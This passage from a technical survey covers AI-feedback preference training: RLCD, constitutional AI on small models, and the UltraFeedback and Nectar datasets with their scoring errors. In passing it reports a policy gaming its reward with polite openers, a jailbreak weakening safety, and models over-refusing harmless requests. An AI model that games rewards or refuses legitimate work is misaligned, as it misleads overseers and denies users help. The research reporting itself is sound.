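The reward model's score of 35.6% is too low for random errors to explain. A judge that guesses gets about half the pairs right, and so does one that always picks the second reply, a habit that Yang and colleagues suspected in the 7-billion-parameter model. The reward model must have favored the more harmful reply fairly consistently.

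Yang and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that a small base model may respond to the words of an instruction rather than its meaning. When asked which reply is "less harmful", the model may favor the harmful one because of the word "harmful". Several of Anthropic's instructions also call for a helpful reply, and when the request is dangerous, the more helpful reply is often the more harmful one. The researchers add that the human labels may contain errors and biases.

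They give the most weight to size and prompting. Anthropic's own results suggested that a judge needs both worked examples and well over 10 billion parameters to beat chance on harm. Anthropic's small judges had scored close to 50% and not far below it, but on an easier test, which included only replies that people had placed at one end or the other of a five-point harm scale. Yang and colleagues repeated their experiment with Anthropic's worked examples:

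| Judge | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.6% | 40.6% |
| LLaMA 30B | 45.7% | 57.0% |

The examples helped both judges, but only the larger one rose above chance.

The 7-billion-parameter judge's poor results are most likely due to its own limited ability. Faulty human labels are unlikely to be the main cause, because in Google's experiment PaLM 2 Large matched about 70% of Anthropic's harmlessness labels with a short prompt and no examples. The requests for helpfulness in the instructions don't seem to be the main cause either, because the judge still trained a poor model when Yang and colleagues used four instructions that mention only harm, toxicity, ethics and offense.

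### Labels fixed by the prompt

RLCD labels preference data without a judge. It prompts LLaMA for one good reply and one bad one, rather than sampling two replies to the same prompt and asking which is better. Each prompt includes a description in parentheses just before the reply, such as "ethical response" in one and "unethical response" in the other. RLCD always labels the reply to the first prompt as better, then uses ordinary preference training with a reward model and PPO.

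For harmlessness, the team wrote 16 pairs of descriptions to match Anthropic's 16 instructions. They also attached the opposite description to the assistant's earlier turns in the conversation to sharpen the contrast with the new reply.

Some of these labels are bound to be wrong, because a model asked for an unethical reply may still write a decent one. The error rate depends on how much the descriptions shift the replies. As an invented example, suppose the harmlessness of replies follows a bell curve, and the good description raises the average by one standard deviation over the bad one. The reply to the good prompt would then be better about 76% of the time, an accuracy that no 7-billion-parameter judge in these experiments came close to on harm.

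The drawback is that contrasting prompts produce fewer closely matched pairs, which a reward model learns most from. Yang and colleagues argue that such pairs do more harm than good when the judge can't label them correctly. In one of their examples, both replies went along with an unethical request, yet the judge favored one by 58% to 42%, a stronger preference than it showed on most pairs.

The two prompts also need to be as similar as possible except in the quality being compared. If the bad prompt produced shorter replies, for instance, the reward model could learn to reward length. Even with matched prompts, the policy learned to raise its score by opening with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so the researchers removed many references to politeness from the descriptions.

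For the evaluation, people compared 200 pairs of replies per task on an eight-point scale, and GPT-4 compared 1,000. The table shows how RLCD did against the model trained with the AI judge. The human scores for the two methods add up to 9, so 4.5 means a draw:

| Task | People, 7B | GPT-4, 7B | People, 30B | GPT-4, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5.62 | 84.8% | 4.71 | 60.3% |
| Helpfulness on the same prompts | 4.64 | 71.0% | 4.50 | 55.3% |
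| Helpfulness on ordinary prompts | 5.88 | 85.4% | 4.51 | 47.8% |
| Story outlines | 5.97 | 78.5% | 4.76 | 35.9% |

RLCD won easily when the 7-billion-parameter model produced the data. With the 30-billion-parameter model, the two methods were close. People slightly preferred RLCD's story outlines, while GPT-4 chose the other model's 64% of the time. On the 200 outlines that both GPT-4 and human raters evaluated, they agreed only 59% of the time, which is another reason not to rely on GPT-4 to compare models of similar quality.

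GPT-4 rated RLCD's replies less harmful than untrained LLaMA's 82.8% of the time, and less harmful than those of the model trained with the 7-billion-parameter judge 84.8% of the time. Training with that judge therefore seems to have made LLaMA no safer, although nobody compared the trained and untrained models directly. With the 30-billion-parameter judge, the figures were 78.9% and 60.3%, so the larger judge did help.

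The reward model in the 30-billion run agreed with people on only 45.7% of harmlessness pairs. Yang and colleagues suggest that the human labels may be partly at fault, because Anthropic's crowdworkers had often rewarded evasive replies.

The judge with worked examples also suggests that agreement with people can be a poor guide to choosing a judge. It was the only one to agree with people about harm more often than chance, at 57.0%, and GPT-4 rated the resulting model somewhat less harmful than RLCD's. But that model answered many prompts with the same apology and offer to ask some questions, even when a user had only mentioned flying from Los Angeles to Atlanta. Yang and colleagues suspect that the examples, which were all about harm, outweighed the instructions to be helpful.

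In the paper's most informative test, the researchers kept RLCD's pairs of replies but had LLaMA relabel them using Anthropic's instructions, then trained a model on each set of labels. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, GPT-4 judged the model trained on RLCD's original labels less harmful 86.0% of the time. With the 30-billion-parameter version, this fell to 54.6%, and on story outlines LLaMA's labels produced the better model, which won 63.6% of comparisons. The smaller LLaMA could therefore write a good reply and a bad one on request but couldn't reliably tell them apart afterward, a weakness that had mostly gone in the larger one.

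Preference training added less than these comparisons suggest. Yang and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the good replies alone, which is close to what Self-Align does. With data from the 7-billion-parameter model, people rated the SFT model about as harmless as the RLCD model (4.49 against 4.51), though GPT-4 preferred RLCD 69.7% of the time. Training on the bad replies too made a clearer difference to ordinary helpfulness, which people scored at 5.73 for RLCD and 3.27 for SFT.

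### Hugging Face's critique and revision

Better small models were available by the time Hugging Face tried the other half of the method. It started with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a chat model from the French company Mistral that followed instructions well and had few safety guardrails. The model was therefore similar to the helpful but not yet harmless assistant that Anthropic had started with.

Hugging Face took about 42,600 prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. Mistral answered each prompt, criticized its answer under one of Anthropic's principles, and rewrote it. Hugging Face ran this cycle once, compared with four times in Anthropic's work.

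The principles alone were not enough. Mistral tended to begin its revisions with phrases like "sure, here is a revised response", and a model trained on those revisions would learn to produce the same phrases in its answers to users. Hugging Face addressed this by giving Mistral a few complete demonstrations of an answer, a critique and a clean revision. Anthropic had published demonstrations, but the team wrote new ones because the underlying models were so different. The team concluded that small models in particular need demonstrations, a good system prompt, or some cleaning of their output.

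Hugging Face then used half of the data, about 21,300 prompts with their revised answers, for SFT. It turned the other half into preference pairs for DPO, with the revised answer as the preferred one and Mistral's first answer as the rejected one. No judge compared the two answers, so the labels depended only on how each answer was produced, as in RLCD. The labels are wrong whenever a revision fails, and Hugging Face reports that the critique sometimes missed the harm in an answer.

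Anthropic's fine-tuned model wrote both answers in each preference pair, so the labels corrected mistakes it was still making. In Hugging Face's pairs, Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote both answers, but the model being trained is a separate one built from Mistral's base model. DPO therefore teaches the new model to avoid another model's first drafts, including mistakes that SFT may already have removed.

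To keep the new model useful, Hugging Face mixed the revised answers with UltraChat, a large dataset of general conversations. The model scored about 6.25 on MT-Bench when trained on UltraChat alone and about 6.38 when the team added 15% of the constitutional data, and the score kept rising as they added more. Safety training usually makes a model somewhat less helpful, so any gain is welcome, but 0.13 on an 80-question test is small. Hugging Face attributes the gain to distillation, since Mistral-7B-Instruct, a strong chat model, had written all the revisions. The DPO models' scores varied more but showed no clear decline.

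For safety, the team relied on a test it called "vibes based". It gave each model ten harmful requests from the held-out part of the dataset and counted how many answers avoided undesirable content. All ten of the constitutional model's answers did, compared with five from a baseline trained with SFT and DPO but no constitutional data.

Ten prompts are too few to establish much, since a model that handles only 75% of such requests safely would still get a perfect score about one time in 18. The two models differed on five prompts, all in the constitutional model's favor. If they were equally safe, five differences would all favor the same model one time in 16. The constitutional model was probably safer, but the test can't show by how much. The prompts also came from the same source as the training data, so the test doesn't show how the model would handle other kinds of harm.

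DPO could not improve the score on this test because the model already passed all ten prompts after SFT. But the versions with and without DPO also scored the same when the team added a well-known jailbreak prompt, even though both then failed on some requests. The jailbreak weakened the baseline too, and the constitutional models still scored higher than the baseline.

Hugging Face also made a sarcastic variant, modeled on xAI's chatbot Grok, by rewording two principles to call for sarcasm or humor. It recommended the SFT version because DPO had made the model too snarky.

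The recipe's lasting contribution was probably its reusable data and code. In *Multilingual Constitutional AI*, Bevan (2024) extended the recipe to eight languages with Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, and translated Hugging Face's demonstrations into each language. Anthropic and Hugging Face drew principles at random, so a request about theft might come with a principle about sexism. Bevan instead used principles that named the kind of harm each prompt was already labeled with.

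Bevan then trained one model on revisions that followed a critique and another on revisions without one. GPT-4o assessed the answers to 600 held-out requests:

| Model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Baseline without constitutional data | 31% |
| Trained on critiques and revisions | 25% |
| Trained on revisions only | 14% |
| Mistral's own chat version | 25% |

The baseline had no DPO stage, so comparing it with the trained models isn't quite fair. The two trained models can be compared fairly, and the gap of 11 points between them on 600 requests is too large to be chance. It contradicts Anthropic's finding that critiques made small models more harmless and made no noticeable difference to large ones. Bevan suspects the data, because unwanted remarks about the revision were much more common when there had been a critique. Bevan couldn't determine why, and the demonstrations and filters didn't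 remove them all. The result may therefore reflect messy output more than the value of critiques. Bevan also hadn't yet measured helpfulness, which matters because a model that refuses more often would also produce fewer harmful answers.

### Replications on small models since 2025

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, applied both halves of the method to Llama 3-8B, a base model Meta released in 2024. Zhang first taught the model to follow instructions, then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 of its own revised answers to Anthropic's provocative prompts. Finally, Zhang used DPO to train the fine-tuned model on about 5,000 pairs of its answers. GPT-4o labeled these pairs, so only the first half tests whether a small model can supply its own feedback.

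The method made the model safer but less useful. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, the share that drew a harmful answer fell from 71% to 42%. The model's MT-Bench score also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46, mostly because its score on the second part of each two-part question fell from 5.28 to 4.28. The finished model sometimes ended an answer by repeatedly wishing the user a great day and offering further help.

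Zhang traced the loop to the first stage, where many of the revisions contained strings of repeated emojis. The model had learned to repeat emojis and then began repeating whole sentences. Zhang concludes that self-improvement, like reasoning, emerges only in larger models. The experiment doesn't establish this, since it includes only one size of model and no run with clean data. Zhang also describes fine-tuning on the revised answers alone, whereas Anthropic and Hugging Face mixed in ordinary helpful conversations. That difference, rather than model size, could explain some of the lost helpfulness.

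Zhang's *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering* tried removing the emojis from the training data. GPT-4o-mini deleted them, along with repetitions and other debris, from the revisions before SFT and from the pairs of answers before DPO. It was instructed never to make an answer more or less willing to help. Training went smoothly, and by the end the model favored the winning answer in 67.6% of pairs. But the project reports only measurements from training, with no figures for safety, helpfulness or repetition in the finished model, so it doesn't yet show that cleaning the data solved the problem.

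*How Effective is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (Chacón Menke and Tan, 2025) tests self-critique and revision without training the models further. Four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each answered 90 harmful requests, criticized their answers and rewrote them. The models already had safety training, so the researchers first removed it with abliteration, a technique that suppresses the internal signal associated with refusing.

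Self-critique worked for the two models based on Llama. It worked best for a version that DeepSeek had trained to reason before answering, eliminating that model's harmful content in several categories. Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 improved much less. Their critiques often missed harmful answers, and some suggested ways to make those answers more effective. Llama 3.1 often identified the harm but added a warning to the answer instead of withdrawing it.

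Abliteration may explain much of the difference between the models. On a test of everyday moral judgment, it lowered Qwen's score from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but lowered Llama 3.1's by less than a point. After the procedure, Qwen almost always answered "no" when asked whether an action was wrong. It could still identify harmful situations in multiple-choice questions, so much of the knowledge remained, but the model didn't apply it when asked for a critique. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA in Yang and colleagues' experiment may have had a similar problem, since it could produce a harmless reply on request but could not pick one out.

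### Whether the size limit still holds

An 8-billion-parameter model can now provide useful feedback for its own safety training, at least if it has already learned to follow instructions. Anthropic's early finding that a model needs well over 10 billion parameters to assess harm therefore no longer holds as a general rule.

The clearest case is *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to describe how it handles a certain kind of request, such as one that invites hate speech. The model then answered requests of that kind. A jury of copies of the same model, each told to reason from a different school of ethics, scored whether the answers followed the rule the model had stated. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for following its own rules.

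After this training, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the HarmBench benchmark fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. The model also refused 10% of harmless requests from real users, up from 1%, a tenfold increase that Pres and colleagues call a small shift. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge changed by no more than about two points.

A model can be perfectly consistent by saying it refuses everything and then doing so, or by adopting a rule as vague as "be safe", so Pres and colleagues had to penalize unnecessary refusals and continue ordinary instruction training alongside the RL. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had also been through Meta's own safety training, which explains why it began at 15% rather than the 71% that Zhang measured on a different test. The experiment shows that a small model can refine safe behavior it has already learned, which is easier than learning it from scratch.

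A more detailed set of principles also works at this scale. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's current constitution for Claude into a rubric of 329 criteria, and used 89 of them. Three models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) each scored sets of candidate answers on these criteria and also ranked the answers. The researchers worked out how much each criterion weighed in the rankings. They could then change a weight, select the answers that scored best under the new weights, and fine-tune the model on them. For example, when they increased the reward for fulfilling requests, the models became more helpful but also more harmful.

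Gaebler and colleagues compared the resulting rewards with those of established reward models on answers where helpfulness conflicts with avoiding harm. The rewards built from Gemma's and Qwen's judgments agreed with the established models about as often as those models agreed with each other. The reward from GPT-OSS, the largest of the three, agreed less often. GPT-OSS uses only a fraction of its parameters for each word, so its nominal size is somewhat misleading, but the result is still a reason not to treat parameter count as a measure of judgment.

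Self-critique works only above a certain model size, which depends on the task. In mathematics, *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared it with sampling more answers. At 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, self-critique did worse for the same amount of computation. In a simpler comparison that included a 7-billion-parameter model, the disadvantage disappeared at that size, because larger models are better at judging their own work. Mathematics is an unfavorable case because revision can only make a correct answer worse, whereas it can gradually improve a reply to a harmful request. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a critic that shares the writer's blind spots will miss the same errors, whatever the model's size. Self-critique also cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks.

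Many researchers use a large model to critique a small model's answers instead of having the small model critique its own. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026) examines how different constitutions change a model's behavior. A 405-billion-parameter Llama variant wrote the critiques and revisions for Mistral 7B, while the larger models, of 35 and 123 billion parameters, revised their own answers. All the constitutions made Mistral 7B safer, but one that taught deference to human authority left it more willing to help with harmful requests than one based on Aristotle's virtues did. The larger models showed the same difference after training on their own revisions, so it did not depend on having a stronger critic.

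## Preference datasets labeled by GPT-4: UltraFeedback and Nectar

By the end of 2023, a laboratory that wanted to try preference training could download answers that GPT-4 had already scored or ranked instead of running an AI judge itself. Researchers at Tsinghua University and several partners released UltraFeedback in October, and a group at the University of California, Berkeley, released Nectar in November. Developers trained open chat models such as Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Starling on one or the other, so an error in the labels could affect many models.

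### Building UltraFeedback

Cui and colleagues collected 63,967 prompts for UltraFeedback. They took 20,000 from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, and 10,000 each from UltraChat and Evol-Instruct, two sets of model-written instructions. The rest came from FLAN, a collection of academic language tasks, and from FalseQA and TruthfulQA, two sets of questions designed to elicit false answers.

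For each prompt, the researchers drew four models at random from a pool of 17 and collected an answer from each. The pool ranged from GPT-4 and Google's Bard down to the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca, and it included some families in several sizes, such as Llama 2 Chat at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers mixed sizes to keep a reward model from learning to recognize an answer's style instead of its quality. Models from one family write alike but differ in ability, so the same style appears in both good and bad answers.

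UltraFeedback used written principles at this stage, only to make the answers more varied. The researchers wrote one principle for each of several qualities, had GPT-4 write ten more for each, and added one at random to the instructions a model received before the prompt. One principle is to use words such as "perhaps" when unsure, and another is to end the answer with a percentage for confidence. In Self-Align, by contrast, the principles described how the finished assistant should behave.

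For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a separate written rubric for each. On instruction-following, an irrelevant answer earns a 1, an answer that meets the user's goal but neglects a restriction earns a 3, and one that meets every requirement earns a 5. GPT-4 saw all four answers together so that it would score them by the same standard, and it had to give a reason for each score. This produced just over a million scores.

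In a published example, a user asks for the general consensus on when to take vitamin D. GPT-4 gave its own answer a 4 for instruction-following, Falcon 40B's a 3, and those of Llama 2 Chat 70B and UltraLM 13B the full 5. It marked the first two down for lack of detail, although the user had asked only for the consensus. The longer answers scored higher. This looks like the preference for long answers that Hugging Face had found in GPT-4 that year, though a single example can't establish a bias.

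In a separate pass, GPT-4 acted as a teacher, reading one answer at a time and writing a critique with suggestions. It also gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 10, and these scores later caused problems.

### From four sets of scores to one pair

Each prompt has four answers, which make six possible pairs. Cui and colleagues trained their own reward model on 340,025 of the about 384,000 pairs, and presumably dropped the rest because the scores tied. People who trained with DPO usually wanted one pair per prompt. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes the common rule, which takes the answer with the highest mean score as the chosen one and a random one of the other three as the rejected one.

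Suppose GPT-4 gives these (invented) scores:

| Answer | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.00 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.25 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |

Answer A is chosen, and B, C and D each have a one-in-three chance of being the rejected answer. If D is drawn, the pair records an obvious difference. If B is drawn, one point less for A would have made the pair a tie, and the pair teaches the model to prefer the less truthful answer. DPO treats the two pairs alike because its loss doesn't include the size of the gap between winner and loser.

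The reward model that Cui and colleagues trained, UltraRM, did use the gap. Its loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

where the margin $m$ is the difference between the two answers' scores, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With a margin of 1, the reward model has to put the winner a full point ahead just to reach the loss that equal scores would give without a margin. A pair like A and D therefore pushes the scores further apart than a pair like A and B.

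Some of the preferred responses are wrong. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), a Korean group unrelated to the Google study of AI labels, give an example from UltraFeedback in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*. The prompt asks for only a short answer to the question of who sings "Jim Dandy to the Rescue" in the movie *Overboard*. The correct answer is LaVern Baker.

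| Answer | UltraFeedback score |
|---|---|
| Cher, followed by an unrelated question and its answer | 3.25 |
| LaVern Baker | 2.75 |
| Mr. Featherstone, followed by more off-topic questions | 3.00 |
| Adam Sandler (Confidence: 70%) | 2.50 |

The fourth model had evidently received the principle about stating its confidence. The rule always prefers the Cher answer, which is wrong. One time in three, the rejected answer is the only correct one, and the rest of the time the model learns to prefer one wrong answer to another.

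### How well the labels predict human choices

To test the labels, Cui and colleagues trained 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 reward models and measured how often each one picked the answer people had preferred in four human-labeled datasets. One version learned only from UltraFeedback's four scores. The full UltraRM also learned from about 410,000 human comparisons, which made up more than half of its training data. A third version used the same mixture but replaced the mean of the four scores with GPT-4's overall score.

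| Training data | Anthropic Helpful | OpenAI WebGPT | OpenAI Summarization | Stanford Human Preferences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback only | 66.7% | 65.1% | 66.8% | 68.4% | 66.8% |
| UltraFeedback and human data | 71.0% | 65.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 71.0% |
| The same, with overall scores | 71.0% | 62.0% | 73.0% | 73.6% | 69.9% |

The human data helped unevenly across the four tests behind the average. It added 4 to 7 points on the three tests that came from the same sources as the data, but only 0.1 on WebGPT, which none of these models had trained on. UltraRM apparently learned from the human comparisons what each dataset's raters liked, and very little about good answers in general. For a developer with a new task and no human labels, 65% on WebGPT is probably the most useful number in the table.

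Cui and colleagues write that even the version without human data surpassed all the other open reward models. This is true of the average scores, where the best of the others, Ziya, got 60.1%, but not of every dataset. OpenAssistant's reward model beat the UltraFeedback-only model on Anthropic's data, with 67.6%, and on summaries, with 71.8%. Ziya was also smaller and built on the older LLaMA.

Overall scores did worse than the mean of the four aspect scores, mainly on WebGPT. The researchers suggest that splitting quality into aspects may make each judgment more precise, or that GPT-4 may have been more consistent because it graded the four answers together, while it gave overall scores to one answer at a time. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't separate their effects.

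UltraRM also improved a chat model, UltraLM 13B. With one answer per AlpacaEval prompt, the model beat text-davinci-003 76.5% of the time. The win rate rose to 84.6% when UltraRM picked the better of two answers, and to 91.5% when it picked the best of 16. Training the same model with PPO raised its average win rate on three chat benchmarks from 52.9% to 69.7%, but its average on nine tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning rose by only a point. GPT-4 judged all the chat benchmarks and had also labeled about 45% of the pairs that trained UltraRM, so some of the improvement probably comes from matching GPT-4's preferences.

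### Where GPT-4 and people disagreed

The researchers used human raters to check for this risk. Three students compared 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed, so random guessing would agree 33% of the time. GPT-4 matched an individual student on 59.7% of pairs on average, while the students matched each other on 55–58%. GPT-4 matched the majority of the three on 68.6%.

This is in line with what Zheng and colleagues had found on MT-Bench, but it is weaker evidence about UltraFeedback than it seems, since only 100 of the pairs came from the dataset and the other 300 came from the three chat benchmarks. The comparison with the majority also slightly favors GPT-4. The paper reports that each student matched the majority of "the other three judges" on 60–63% of pairs, but for a student, those judges were two people and GPT-4.

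Cui and colleagues then used the benchmark pairs to see whether people would have given their PPO-trained model the same win rates as GPT-4 did. They left out pairs on which all three students disagreed and added Claude 3 Sonnet as a second AI judge:

| Judge | AlpacaEval | Evol-Instruct | UltraChat | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% | 67.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 95.1% | 59.6% | 73.5% | 76.1% |
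| Majority of people | 78.5% | 68.1% | 46.3% | 64.3% |

The paper describes the human evaluations as mostly consistent with GPT-4's. The averages are only three points apart, but that is because large differences on individual benchmarks cancel out. People gave the model a win rate 11 points higher than GPT-4 did on Evol-Instruct and almost 15 points lower on UltraChat, where the two AI judges agreed that the model won easily. Each benchmark contributed only about 90 pairs, so the individual figures are rough. Still, testing on UltraChat alone would have given a very different picture of how much people liked the model.

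Part of the disagreement came from coding, math and logic questions, where the students called more ties and GPT-4 recorded more losses for the new model. The researchers asked an expert to work out the correct answers and counted a win whenever only one of the two models was right. The result was close to the students', so GPT-4 had underrated the model. GPT-4 had also misjudged math answers on MT-Bench, where it often accepted wrong solutions, so UltraFeedback's labels for such questions are suspect too.

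Cui and colleagues also acknowledge that every conversation in UltraFeedback is a single prompt and answer, and that they deliberately added no conversations about safety. A model trained on it learns to be helpful by GPT-4's standards, but the dataset does little to make the model harmless, which was the purpose of constitutional AI.

### Nectar's rankings

Nectar has more prompts than UltraFeedback, more answers to each, and simpler labels. According to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*, Nectar contains 183,000 chat prompts with seven answers each, from models including GPT-4, two versions of GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 ranked the answers from best to worst. *Are You Sure?* (2024), which copied the procedure to build its own dataset, describes Nectar's prompts as human-written and drawn from public collections such as LMSYS-Chat-1M,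 a set of real conversations with chatbots.

Each Nectar ranking of seven answers yields 21 pairs, which gives the dataset its advertised 3.8 million comparisons, about 11 times as many as UltraFeedback. The pairs from one ranking are not separate judgments, so if GPT-4 puts the worst answer first, six of them are wrong. A ranking also doesn't show whether the top answer was excellent or only the least bad of the seven, which UltraFeedback's scores are meant to show.

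Position bias is harder to correct in a long list. GPT-4 tended to give the highest ranks to the first two answers it saw. Google's researchers had labeled every pair in both orders and averaged the results, but seven answers can appear in 5,040 orders. Nectar's builders instead told GPT-4 to explain its ranking by comparing pairs of answers in a random order they specified. A language model's ranking depends on the text it has just written, so this should keep GPT-4 from always discussing the answers at the top of the list first and then favoring them.

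Randomizing the order keeps the errors from all skewing the rankings in the same direction. Any one ranking can still be wrong, but over thousands of prompts the errors act as noise instead of teaching a reward model something false. Some of that noise is visible in the dataset for *Are You Sure?*, for which GPT-4 repeatedly ranked seven answers to each of 2,762 prompts in shuffled orders. Some of the rankings changed from one attempt to the next, and the paper proposes training only on the prompts where they stayed consistent.

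Zhu, Frick and colleagues trained a chat model on Nectar. Its model card, *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, limits the dataset to noncommercial use, subject to OpenAI's terms for the output of its models, among other conditions. The cheap labels from GPT-4 thus came with a restriction that labels from paid raters would not have had.

### Wrong scores and leaked test questions

Argilla, a company that makes software for inspecting and labeling data, found the worst error in UltraFeedback while preparing to train its own chat model, Notus. Its staff sorted the data by overall score, read the highest-scoring chosen answers, and found some that were plainly bad. GPT-4's critiques of these answers were very negative, yet they had the maximum score of 10. Argilla found hundreds of such cases, reported the bug, and told the Hugging Face team behind Zephyr, whose training pairs contained the same mismatch.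 Argilla later put the number of problem examples at about 2,000.

The 2,000 answers with a false 10 are less than 1% of all answers, but they affect a larger share of the preference pairs. Zephyr's pairs were based on the overall scores, and an answer with a false 10 is almost always the preferred one. If each of the 2,000 belonged to a different prompt, a bad answer would have been preferred for about 3% of all prompts.

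Argilla fixed this by ignoring the overall scores and using the mean of the four aspect scores, as in the example above. In an edit to the Notus model card, dvilasuero reports that this changed the chosen answer for about half of the prompts. The faulty scores can account for only a small part of that. For most of the rest, GPT-4 had given its highest overall score to one answer and its highest aspect scores, on average, to another, although ties in the overall scores probably contributed. Two unrelated rankings of four answers would have the same winner a quarter of the time, so agreement on about half of the prompts is not impressive.

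According to the release note on Ollama, Notus, trained with Zephyr's recipe on the new pairs, did better than Zephyr on AlpacaEval. The model card doesn't settle whether corrected overall scores would work as well as the means. UltraRM's results on WebGPT suggest the means work better, but it isn't clear whether the overall scores in that experiment still contained the bug.

The other problem was that UltraFeedback's prompts included all of TruthfulQA, a popular benchmark. Training on UltraFeedback exposes a model to those questions, along with answers that GPT-4 scored for truthfulness, so a high TruthfulQA score afterward may partly reflect memorization. Cui and colleagues had checked the dataset against the three chat benchmarks they planned to use, removed 48 prompts that shared a run of 13 words with a test question, and advised other users to check their own benchmarks.

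In the Hugging Face discussion thread *TruthfulQA contamination*, YodelJudo credits the Allen Institute for AI with showing the overlap and asks the makers of one model whether they filtered the data. YodelJudo also names two cleaned versions, from the Allen Institute and Argilla. Nectar may have the same problem. In their model card, Zhu and colleagues thank UltraFeedback's publisher, OpenBMB, among the providers of datasets and base models, but the card doesn't list where the prompts came from.

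### Choosing which pairs to train on

Correcting the scores doesn't change the other half of the rule, the random choice of a rejected answer. Melikidze and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich, tested how much this random choice matters. They collected new answers from 30 open models to the prompts in the Allen Institute's cleaned version of UltraFeedback, and an AI judge scored the answers on the same four aspects. They then built a dataset with each of several rules for pairing answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model with DPO and, separately, a reward model on each dataset.

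The table shows the improvement over the starting model, in points out of 100. The DPO column averages four benchmarks, which test math, instruction following, truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and general chat.

| How the rule picks a pair | Answers the judge must score | Gain from DPO | Gain for reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's original pairs | none (existing labels) | 3.7 | 29.5 |
| UltraFeedback's rule, new answers | 4 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
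| Two answers at random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Two answers likely to be the best (DTS) | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Best and worst of all 30 (MaxMin) | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| A large Qwen model over a tiny one (DeltaQwen) | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| Likely best and likely worst (DRTS) | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

UltraFeedback's rule for choosing pairs of answers did no better than picking two at random and asking the judge which was better. The researchers treat differences below 0.8 points for DPO and 2 points for reward models as noise. By that standard, random pairs did slightly better for DPO and equally well for reward models. Replacing the 2023 answers with newer models' answers while keeping the same rule didn't help either. Changing the rule more than tripled the gain from DPO.

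A simple calculation suggests why. If answer quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two random answers differ by 0.33 on average. UltraFeedback's rule raises the gap only to 0.4, because the best of four averages 0.8 and the other three average 0.4. The best and worst of 30 differ by 0.94 on average. Pairs with a large gap are also harder to mislabel. Yang and colleagues had made a similar argument for RLCD, whose contrasting prompts avoid closely matched pairs that a weak judge would get wrong.

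Scoring all 30 answers is expensive, so Melikidze and colleagues wanted to predict which two would be far apart before asking the judge. They trained a reward model as the labels came in. It consists of several small networks on top of a shared language model, and where the networks disagree, its prediction is uncertain. For each prompt, DeltaUCB picks the pair of answers $j$ and $k$ with the largest optimistic gap:

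$$\big(\hat r_j + \beta s_j\big) - \big(\hat r_k - \beta s_k\big)$$

Here $\hat r$ is an answer's predicted score, $s$ is its uncertainty, and $\beta$ sets how much the uncertainty counts. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and answer A has a predicted score of 2.0 with an uncertainty of 0.5, B has 1.0 with 0.2, and C has 1.2 with 1.0. The optimistic gap between A and B is 2.5 − 0.8 = 1.7, and the gap between A and C is 2.5 − 0.2 = 2.3. The method sends A and C to the judge, even though B's predicted score is lower, because C could turn out to be very bad. DRTS pursues the same goal by drawing scores at random from the plausible range.

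With these two methods, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs trained a better chat model than 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback's rule. The methods need fewer labels, but they still require generating 30 answers to every prompt, which the researchers say takes a lot of computation.

DeltaQwen always takes the answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as the winner and the answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter one as the loser, without using a judge. This gave the largest gain from DPO, mostly because of AlpacaEval 2, the chat benchmark. On the other three benchmarks, DRTS was slightly ahead, by 8.3 points to 7.7. For training reward models, DeltaQwen was the worst rule, and its pairs were far worse than random ones. Melikidze and colleagues blame the lack of variety. A reward model that sees the same two models in every pair can learn to tell them apart without learning much about quality, which doesn't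 help it compare answers from other models.

DeltaQwen also did much worse when the researchers replaced DPO with two related algorithms, IPO and SimPO. With large datasets, random pairs and UltraFeedback's rule did better under these algorithms than under DPO. Which pairs are best therefore depends on the training method.

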